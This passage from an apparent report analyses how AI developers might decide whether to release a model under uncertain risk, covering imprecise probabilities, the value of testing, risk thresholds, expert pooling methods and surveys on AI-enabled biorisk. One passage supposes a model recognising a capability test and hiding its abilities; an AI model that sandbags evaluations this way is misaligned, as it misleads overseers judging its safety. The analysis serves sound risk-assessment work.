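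The worst-case rule handles the bets correctly if the person looks ahead and counts total winnings. If they have taken A, they can add B and be sure of $5, or stop and face an expected loss of up to $5, so they would add B. If they have refused A, they would also refuse B, because B's expected value on its own could be as low as −$7.50. The choice about A is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, so they take A. Chandler makes the underlying point in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the payoff from one bet depends on what the person does about the other. *Imprecise Probabilities*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that Elga has acknowledged in an erratum that a rule of this kind forbids refusing both bets. It also notes that the rule has counterintuitive results in other problems, and that some philosophers accept that refusing both bets can be reasonable.

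Elga's argument is therefore weaker than it first appeared, but it still shows why a developer should judge connected decisions together, including those about spending on safeguards, instead of applying a cautious rule to each one separately.

The second objection concerns consistency over time and applies to the worst-case rule in particular. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), a draft of a paper that appeared the next year, uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A bet that pays 10 on red or yellow has an expected value of 6.67. The same bet on black or yellow might be worth only 3.33, so the cautious person plans to choose red or yellow.

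Now the person learns whether the ball is yellow before making the final choice between red and black. If it is not yellow, the chance of black is at least one in three, while the chance of red could be zero. The cautious person switches to black and so ends up with the bet they had rejected. Someone who foresees this would even pay to avoid hearing the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who chooses not to look at available data should be embarrassed. They also construct a case in which such a person's later choices depend on money they have already spent and cannot recover.

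Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the information itself still has positive value. The person gives it up to commit themselves to the original plan, because they fear they would later change their mind. If they could bind themselves to bet on red, the news would do no harm.

The problem could arise with a real capability test, because a model might recognise the test and hide what it can do. Suppose that the developer starts with a single probability of danger of 0.95 per cent, just low enough to release. The test clears 90 per cent of safe models and an unknown share of dangerous ones, anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. The probability of danger then lies between 0.1 and 1.05 per cent after a clear result, and between 0 and 7.9 per cent after an alarm. Either result widens the single probability into a range that crosses the release threshold, which theorists call dilation.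 A developer using the worst-case rule would release the model without the test but withhold it after either result, so it has a reason not to run the test.

A developer that doesn't know how often its test misses a dangerous ability would do better to find out, for example by running the test on models known to have that ability. Deciding in advance how to respond to each result also reduces the temptation to reinterpret it, but this can't make up for not knowing the test's error rate.

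### What it is worth to wait

So far the choice has been between releasing now and never releasing, but a developer that withholds a model today can still release it next month. It cannot take back weights it has published. Two 1974 papers showed why this difference matters even to someone indifferent to risk. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Preserving it keeps open the option of building later, when people know more about its worth. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, because the averages leave out what they could learn by waiting.

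This extra value of keeping an option open is called option value. It is only as large as the improvement that new information could make to the decision. If the developer would learn nothing during the delay, or would do the same thing whatever it learned, waiting has no option value.

Take a test that is right 90 per cent of the time either way: it clears 90 per cent of safe models and raises an alarm on 90 per cent of dangerous ones. The developer releases the model only if the test clears it. Suppose first that p is 2 per cent, and picture 1,000 such models, of which 980 are safe and 20 are dangerous. The test clears 882 of the safe ones, each bringing a benefit of 1, and 2 of the dangerous ones, each causing a loss of 99. The average value is

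(882 − 2 × 99)/1,000 = 0.684

Without the test, releasing would have an expected value of 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1, so the developer would withhold and get 0. The test is therefore worth 0.684 before subtracting any losses from delay.

Testing first is worth 0.9(1 − p) − 0.1 × 99p, or 0.9 − 10.8p. When p is 0.2 per cent, this is 0.878, only 0.078 more than the 0.8 from releasing immediately. When p is 5 per cent, testing first is worth 0.36, compared with 0 for withholding.

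| Probability of danger before the test | Best value without the test | Value of testing first | Gain from the test | Probability of danger after a clear result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8 (release) | 0.878 | 0.078 | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 0 (withhold) | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.23% | 15.5% |
| 5% | 0 (withhold) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.58% | 32.1% |

The gain is largest, at 0.792, when p is at the 1 per cent threshold, and falls on both sides. Its lowest value in the range is 0.078, when p is 0.2 per cent. So if the loss from delay is less than 0.078, testing first is the best option at every probability from 0.2 to 5 per cent. It is therefore the choice under the worst-case rule, E-admissibility, maximality and the weighted mix, and for anyone who uses a single probability from the range, so people who disagree about releasing the model should still be able to agree to test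 it first.

The optimists and pessimists should also agree on the decision afterwards, even though their probabilities will still differ. A clear result brings the whole range below 1 per cent, and an alarm raises the whole range above it.

Since B is 1, a loss of 0.078 from delay is about 8 per cent of the benefit of a safe model. If that benefit would arrive evenly over a year, until a better model replaced this one, 8 per cent is about four weeks. That is enough time for many automated tests and some expert-led ones, but not for a laboratory trial like the one in 2025. If the delay reduces the benefit by 0.2, anyone whose probability is below about 0.34 per cent would rather release at once, so people no longer all agree to test first. People with higher probabilities would still want to test first until the loss reached 0.36, when the most pessimistic would prefer to withhold the model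 without testing.

The agreement also depends on the test being good. If evaluators draw out a model's abilities poorly, the test might miss half of the dangerous models and still raise a false alarm on a tenth of the safe ones. Someone who starts with a 0.2 per cent probability that the model is dangerous would then move to 0.99 per cent after an alarm and release anyway. Someone who starts at 5 per cent would move to 2.8 per cent after a clear result and still withhold. The test has no value to either person because it changes neither decision. It helps only people who start between about 0.2 and 1.8 per cent. Improving a weak test can therefore be a better use of time than running it.

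A person can accept this reasoning without using ranges. In *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter prefers to give a single probability and say how easily it would change. In a release decision, this second piece of information helps determine whether to wait. If one good test could move a 2 per cent estimate to 0.2 or 15 per cent, the developer should run the test before deciding, but if nothing available could move the estimate, the developer should decide now.

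Releasing a model can be a way to learn about it, if the developer can reverse the release. Suppose a company keeps the model on its own servers and could withdraw it after a tenth of the harm had occurred. L then falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises to 9.2 per cent, which is above the whole range, so everyone should prefer this release to withholding the model. Preventing only about four-fifths of the loss would raise the threshold to 5 per cent. Safeguards that blocked the same share of the harm would have the same effect.

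The calculation is the best argument for releasing in stages, but it applies only to harms that can be detected early. A company would probably notice a wave of fraud while it was still small. But it might not learn that someone had used the model to make a pathogen until after the outbreak, when withdrawing the model would prevent very little. If the company publishes the weights, L stays at 99 because it cannot withdraw them.

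### Precaution and the cost of delay

The precautionary principle offers a simpler answer to irreversible risks. In the version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is consistent with the threshold formula, under which a 2 per cent probability that a model is dangerous is enough to hold it back when L is 99. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not release a model until the evidence shows that it is safe.

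The strong version of the precautionary principle resembles the worst-case rule and shares its main weakness: only the upper end of the range affects the decision. Suppose the range runs from 0.2 to 1.1 per cent, so that release is worth between 0.8 and −0.1. A developer following the worst-case rule would still withhold the model, giving up a possible gain of 0.8 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. If the range comes from a committee, its most worried member effectively makes the decision. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version cannot guide anyone, because inaction also carries risks and the principle would forbid that too.

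Delay can do permanent harm. If a model would speed up the search for a treatment, patients who die in the meantime gain nothing from a later release. A long delay could also remove the head start that software defenders would have had over attackers. In the simplest version of Arrow and Fisher's problem, the land is still there to build on next year, but a model loses value as newer ones appear, so waiting preserves only part of the option. The calculation should include these losses from delay, which outweigh the value of a test if they are large enough. They do not remove the case for precaution in general. With B = 1 and L = 99, someone who puts the probability of harm at 5 per cent should not release the model without a test, however long the test would take, because never releasing it is better than releasing it now.

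If a competitor is likely to release an equivalent model, the developer's decision matters less, but release is no more justified. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a competitor will soon do so whatever the developer does. Withholding then prevents only a fifth of the harm, so L falls from 99 to 19.8. It also forgoes only a fifth of the benefits, because the rival's model would supply them too, so B falls from 1 to 0.2. The threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 19.8), which is still 1 per cent. Reducing L but not B would wrongly raise it to 4.8 per cent.

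The threshold rises if the developer counts its own sales as part of B, because waiting would lose them to the rival. Those sales give the company a reason to release, but they do not make release better for the public. A better argument for release is that the developer's model, if it has stronger safeguards than the rival's, may draw ordinary users away from the riskier product. It would do little to reduce misuse, however, because an attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest protection.

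*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also warns that if each company subtracts the risk it expects from its competitors when it counts its own, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Each company's forecast then helps make the others' come true. Clauses that let a developer relax its rules when a competitor has moved first need to guard against this, for instance by requiring that the competitor's model has already been released.

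### From acceptable risk to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose connecting this kind of reasoning to companies' rules through risk thresholds, which are limits, set in advance, on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use such thresholds. American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, an operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

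In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found no sign that AI developers had set limits on acceptable risk. They recommend that companies first set such a limit, then trace how a model could lead to harm, and use both to work out which capabilities would push the risk past the limit. Companies would then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose that society would accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year of a successful biological attack, and that 20 groups a year would attempt one with the model's help. The model may then add at most 1 in 200,000 to each group's chance of success, which is too small a change for any trial to measure. Suppose also that only 1 group in 10,000 would get past all the obstacles outside the laboratory. The model could then raise the success rate of the laboratory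 work by up to 5 percentage points without exceeding the limit. A company could use that figure in its capability threshold instead of a phrase like "significantly help". A trial could test it, but would have to be larger than the one in 2025.

The same example shows why many people distrust the method. If 1 group in 1,000 could get past the other obstacles, the permitted rise would be half a percentage point instead of 5. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Koessler and colleagues call the unreliability of risk estimates the main limitation of their proposal. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Having different assessors estimate each step separately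 would make that harder, because none of them would see how their figure affected the result.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. If a model exceeds a threshold, the company might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to stop the release. They also recommend a wider safety margin where the harm would be irreversible, which would mean a lower risk limit for publishing a model's weights than for offering access through a server.

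The objection about unreliable estimates is weaker against this modest use than against an automatic rule. A capability threshold already contains an unstated judgement about acceptable risk, and writing the estimate down at least lets others see which step they disagree with. The period that a risk limit covers needs the same care, because risk accumulates across releases. A developer that made 20 releases, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of being dangerous, would meet a 1 per cent limit on every release but have about a one in six chance of releasing at least one dangerous model.

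## Forecasting experiments on combining experts who disagree

A developer needs a single probability of danger to compare with a decision threshold, but several experts will usually give different ones. Suppose three competent experts put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 0.1, 0.5 and 10 per cent. The developer must either combine these figures or decide without combining them.

### Four pooling formulas

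Pooling means using a formula to combine several people's probabilities into one. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, which here is 3.5 per cent. The median is the middle estimate, here 0.5 per cent.

The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the odds of all n experts together and takes the nth root. The three experts' odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 199 and 1 to 9, so the pooled odds are

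(1/999 × 1/199 × 1/9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0082

which is a probability of about 0.8 per cent. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds.

Extremizing is an adjustment that follows pooling. It pushes the pooled forecast further from 50 per cent, on the grounds that the experts hold different pieces of information. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

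t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which raises the odds to the power a. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2.5, a forecast of 70 per cent becomes 89 per cent.

| Formula | Pooled probability | Decision at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.5% | Withhold |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8% | Release |
| Median | 0.5% | Release |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized with a = 2.5 | 0.03% | Release |

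The same three opinions therefore support opposite decisions. When probabilities are small, the arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest one. Here the most worried expert contributes 3.3 of the 3.5 percentage points. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates. If the most optimistic expert said 0.0001 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the arithmetic mean would still be about 3.5 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall tenfold to 0.08 per cent, and few people could defend either of the expert's two figures over the other. The median would be unchanged in that case, and also if the most worried expert went from 10 to 90 per cent.

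Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the correct rule for combining experts' estimates depends on how the estimates are related. Averaging is correct when the experts rely on rival accounts of the situation and only one account applies. The geometric mean is correct when the experts are repeating the same evidence. Multiplying their odds, with a correction for the starting probability they share, is correct when they have independent evidence.

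Tammet and colleagues then simulated betting with each rule to measure the cost of using the wrong one. With rival accounts, betting on the average made money, while betting on the multiplied odds lost it. With independent evidence, betting on the average still made money, but the winnings grew about a fifth more slowly than with multiplied odds, the correct rule in that case.

The virology dispute described earlier looks like a case of rival accounts, since both sides accept the same test result. If the three experts disagree for that kind of reason, the arithmetic mean is the best of the formulas, and the developer should withhold the model.

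### The IARPA forecasting tournament

The best-known experiments on pooling forecasts come from a tournament funded from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. The project began with 2,246 volunteers, and the paper's results cover 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

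The experiments measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that one variant of the score, weighted by how much each forecaster took part, can reward people for exaggerating.

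The researchers randomly assigned most volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork. A 45-minute course in probability and working in a team each improved accuracy in both years. At the end of the first year, they put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2 per cent, into five elite teams. In the second year, these "superforecasters" had an average score of 0.25 in the first week of a question, compared with 0.38 for untrained people in ordinary teams and 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, the scores were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26.

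Superforecasters also updated more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. Their lead in the first week suggests that updating did not fully explain their advantage. But all the best forecasters joined elite teams, so we cannot separate their skill from the benefit of working together.

Baron and colleagues used the first year's data to test extremizing. It improved the Brier score of the mean forecast from 0.187 to 0.148 among people who rated themselves as more expert on a question, and from 0.196 to 0.139 among those who rated themselves as less expert. The gains were smaller for the median forecast, which improved from 0.176 to 0.160 in the more expert group and from 0.184 to 0.153 in the less expert group.

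There are two proposed explanations for why the average of a group's forecasts is too close to 50 per cent. The first is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best estimate is 99 per cent, a forecaster can err by at most one point upwards but by up to 99 points downwards, which pulls the mean towards 50 per cent but does not affect the median. The second is that forecasters give less extreme estimates because they know they are missing information, some of which others in the group have.

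*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates the second explanation with a coin example. A coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. Two people each see a different toss, and both see heads. Each should give a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss, but someone who had seen both tosses should give three-quarters. The average of the two forecasts is too cautious because it does not reflect the combined evidence.

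Baron and colleagues chose the value of *a* that worked best on the same questions they used to measure the gain, which overstates the gain. They also left out one question that was a near miss and another on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50 per cent. Such surprises matter most to someone worried about catastrophes.

Other analyses support working with log-odds. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a log-odds formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several common methods. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) corrected each person's forecasts for over- or underconfidence before averaging the log-odds, which improved the Brier score by 26.7 per cent over simple averaging. But averaging log-odds did not consistently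 beat simple averaging in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pooled repeated forecasts by AI systems.

### Why the results may not carry over to rare catastrophes

According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the tournament's questions ran for between a month and a year, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 per cent. The results therefore show little about whether people can tell a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Forecasters did worst when they gave extreme answers. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100 per cent made early in a question's run were right only about 70 per cent of the time.

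The Brier score also gives little weight to the errors that matter most for a release, so a method can win a tournament without being good at telling small probabilities apart. If the true probability of danger is 5 per cent and a forecaster says 0.5 per cent, the expected score is only 0.004 worse than that of a perfect forecast, one twenty-fifth of the last-week gap between untrained individuals and untrained teams. But if a developer's threshold is 1 per cent, this error would lead it to release a model it should have withheld.

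Even the best forecasters had trouble with surprises. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as months passed without a fatal clash. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

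Extremizing is especially risky for rare events because it may push the forecast in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that extremizing should push the forecast away from the base rate, the probability everyone would give before seeing specific evidence, rather than away from 50 per cent. It rains in Phoenix on about 10 per cent of days, so a 40 per cent forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30 per cent one.

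Suppose the three experts had agreed on a base rate of 0.1 per cent and then looked at entirely separate evidence. The expert who stayed at 0.1 per cent saw evidence that did not change the odds of danger. The one who moved to 0.5 per cent saw evidence that multiplied the odds by about 5, and the one who moved to 10 per cent saw evidence that multiplied them by 111. Combined, the evidence raises the probability to 36 per cent, far above any of their estimates. With a base rate of 1 per cent, the same three estimates combine to 0.5 per cent. There is no agreed base rate for whether a new kind of AI model is dangerous, so a developer cannot know which calculation applies.

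The case for extremizing weakens further when experts rely partly on the same evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that the right adjustment is then smaller and can even reverse. Experts advising on a release have often read the same test report. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the related objection that the strength of the adjustment is a free choice. This is dangerous in a company that wants to release a model, because a large enough *a* will bring any estimate under 50 per cent below the threshold.

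### Weighting experts by their record

A developer could give more weight to experts who have proved reliable. The classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, does this by creating a track record for each expert during the elicitation. Colson and Cooke (2018) describe the steps in *Expert Elicitation*.

The analyst first writes seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. These questions must come from the experts' own field, because doing well on general-knowledge questions does not predict doing well on questions in that field. Each expert then answers the seed questions and the questions that matter to the decision, giving for each a median and a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer.

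The analyst then scores each expert's calibration, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly through bad luck. About one answer in ten should fall outside such a person's ranges. If three of ten answers fall outside, the score is 0.07, and it drops to 0.01 for four and 0.002 for five. The analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. A range of 5 to 10 per cent is more useful than one of 3 to 90 per cent, provided it honestly reflects the expert's uncertainty.

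Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and informativeness scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst then takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probability distributions. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands, while informativeness scores differ by a factor of about three, so an expert cannot make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

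In one study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 seed questions. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two received any weight. Across 33 studies, just 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance, although all were established in their fields. In a review of six panels that Colson and Cooke cite, experts' ratings of each other correlated with experience and publications but not with performance. A developer therefore has little reason to assume that its most senior biologist gives the most reliable probabilities.

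Judging the weights on the same seed questions that produced them is circular. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this problem in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. The weighted pool beat an equally weighted one in 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

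Cooke replied that removing single questions is unfair to the method. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of heads, another gives it 20 per cent, and it lands on each side equally often, so the two deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a chance of only 32 per cent. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the method does badly whichever toss is removed.

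Later researchers instead set aside groups of seed questions for testing. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, tried almost every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 newer studies, using four-fifths of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better in 26, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if they made no difference.

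The weighted pool scored higher on the product of calibration and informativeness. On new questions, it was about twice as informative as the equally weighted pool, but its calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. This is a drawback for a release decision, because a range that is too narrow may leave out the probability that ought to stop the release. The method's inventor co-wrote the most favourable recent test, although Colson and Cooke also report mixed results from other researchers, including an analysis of 40 older studies that found no significant advantage for weighting.

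A developer could use unpublished capability test results as seed questions. The experts' answers would show who predicts test scores well, but predicting what attackers will do may be a different skill. Colson and Cooke cite a warning by Granger Morgan, an engineer who has studied expert elicitation for decades, that nobody may be expert at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour.

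### What discussion does to accuracy

Experts can also narrow their disagreement by exchanging evidence. In the Delphi method, they give their estimates and reasons separately, a coordinator circulates the answers, and everyone revises their answers over several rounds, with the aim of moving towards consensus. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple pool of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties.

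In the IDEA protocol, which Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and colleagues described in 2017, experts discuss their estimates but don't have to reach consensus. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates without names and leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. Because the final estimates are private, a junior expert can more easily stick to a figure that a senior colleague has criticised.

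The IARPA tournament tested similar arrangements. In its first year, some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some shared their reasons in teams. Averaged across the training groups, their Brier scores in the last week of a question were 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22. Seeing other people's forecasts helped, and discussion seems to have helped more, although the teams had also received lessons in working together.

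These scores measure the accuracy of individual members, not of a pooled forecast. People who work separately make different mistakes, which partly cancel when their forecasts are averaged, while members of a team can all make the same mistake. The results are therefore good evidence that discussion improves individual judgement, but weaker evidence that it improves the pooled forecast. Collecting private estimates before the discussion preserves some of the independence and shows how much each person's estimate changed.

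The choice of formula should also depend on whether the forecasters have discussed their evidence. Baron and colleagues note that if every forecaster already has all the available information, the median needs no extremizing. Extremizing after a thorough discussion would count the benefit of sharing evidence twice.

### Votes and the number of approvals

Committees often vote yes or no without stating probabilities. If every member approves a release when their estimate is below the same threshold, the voting rule is equivalent to a formula for pooling their estimates. With a 1 per cent threshold, two of the three experts would approve and one would object. Majority rule gives the same decision as using the median estimate, and requiring unanimity gives the same decision as using the highest.

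The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed in the 1980s that requiring more approvals reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong rejections. In an invented example, each of five reviewers approves 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Approvals required, out of five | Dangerous models released | Safe models withheld |
|---|---|---|
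| 1 | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

If 2 per cent of models are dangerous and a dangerous release does 99 times as much harm as a safe one does good, requiring four of the five approvals is best. Its average value is 0.89 per model, compared with 0.86 for requiring three and 0.58 for requiring all five. Unanimity is too strict even with such a large possible loss, because it blocks so many safe models. If only 0.2 per cent of models are dangerous, requiring three approvals is best.

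The table's figures are too optimistic if the reviewers have all read the same flawed test report. If they always made the same mistakes, a committee of five would release 20 per cent of dangerous models under any voting rule, just as a single reviewer would. Adding reviewers helps only if they bring different evidence or methods. A vote also doesn't show whether a member objects because they think the model is more dangerous than the others do or because they accept less risk.

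### When any one developer can release

If several developers have similar models, a single approval among all of them is enough to make the capability available. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose that publishing the weights of a certain kind of model would be harmful, and that each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

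1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

and with 20 developers it is 64 per cent. Every developer may be careful and well-meaning. The one that acts is likely to be the one that has underestimated the danger most, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated the value of the prize.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should lean towards what the group would decide. They could share their evidence and decide together, or defer to a body that acts for all of them. If they cannot communicate, each can consider what it would conclude if it learned that all the others had considered the same step and declined. A developer whose estimate was just under its threshold would then probably hold back.

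This reasoning applies most strongly to publishing weights, because one developer can make that decision for everyone and nobody can reverse it. It is weaker when other developers may have held back for commercial reasons, since their restraint is poor evidence of danger. It does not help with a developer that knows the risk and publishes anyway because it expects to profit. Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one would decide for everyone, as in the last row of the table.

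### When to pool and when to show the disagreement

The developer needs to combine the experts' estimates only when they fall on both sides of the threshold, and it should then find out why they differ before choosing a formula. If some experts understood the question differently, the developer should reword it and ask again. If they have seen different evidence, a round of discussion should bring them closer. A formula is most useful for the differences that remain among experts who understand the question the same way and broadly agree on how the harm would happen.

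Experts may still disagree about how the world works, or rely on different methods, as the weather forecasters for D-Day did. Morgan argued in a 2014 paper on the use and abuse of expert elicitation that analysts should often work through the decision separately with each such expert's view, rather than combine the views, so that the decision-maker can see whether the disagreement matters.

For the three experts, this means asking how plausible the most worried one's account has to be before it changes the decision. The other two average 0.3 per cent. If w is the chance that the worried expert is right, the overall probability of danger reaches the 1 per cent threshold when

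10w + 0.3(1 − w) = 1

which gives w ≈ 7 per cent. The decision-maker no longer has to choose between a mean and a median, but has to judge whether there is at least a 7 per cent chance that the worried expert's account is correct. If that account is that novices can get past the practical obstacles with a model's help, the next step is to test whether they can.

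## Surveys of experts and laboratory staff about AI risk

A laboratory trial can show whether novices succeed with a model's help, but not how many people would attempt an attack or how many attempts would cause an epidemic. Researchers have to ask experts to estimate those numbers. Developers have also begun to survey their own staff about what a model can do, because models now pass many of the tests that once showed their limits.

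### Experts' forecasts of an epidemic

The largest survey of expert views on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Fifty-nine per cent of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain abilities and that certain safeguards were in place.

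| Assumption | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard required developers to keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together they remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. A developer controls only the first safeguard, so it can't rely on the 0.4 per cent figure unless governments have also required DNA screening. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up the first safeguard.

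In the second and third rows, the median expert gave a slightly lower figure for half of all non-experts being able to make influenza than for a model doing well on a written test, which is odd because the first sounds far more dangerous. The figures are probably too rough to support such a fine distinction.

Expert estimates give a rough size for the harm, which no capability test does. A rise in yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which combines expert estimates with historical cases, gives a larger figure. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding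 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

A developer could use such figures to estimate L, the loss in the break-even formula. But the figures are for a world where AI in general has the ability, so the developer would still have to estimate how much of the increase its own release would cause.

Most survey participants forecast that AI would not match the best virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards for the forecast date would have been at least five years late.

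Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly risk is now about 1.5 per cent. But the institute later surveyed 77 people about the laboratory trial with 153 novices, and their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The two surveys had different participants, and the second question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, so the results don't show that anyone changed their mind. They do suggest that models' success on the test alarmed people less than the first group's answers implied. A company should be wary of a rule that switches to the experts' higher figure as soon as a model reaches a given score.

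### What narrows disagreement

The 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing the trial's results, they predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12 per cent for the internet-only group and 27 per cent for the AI group. The actual figures were 6.6 per cent and 5.2 per cent. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 per cent for the AI group. The superforecasters' median was 16 per cent, but these groups of respondents were small enough that chance could explain the difference.

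Models could troubleshoot virology on paper sooner than experts expected, but experts then expected too much from models in the laboratory. These errors run in opposite directions, so a developer can't correct for them by shifting every expert forecast the same way.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. The middle half of the 77 estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. The institute has twice tried to reduce such disagreement on questions of catastrophic risk by having experts talk to each other.

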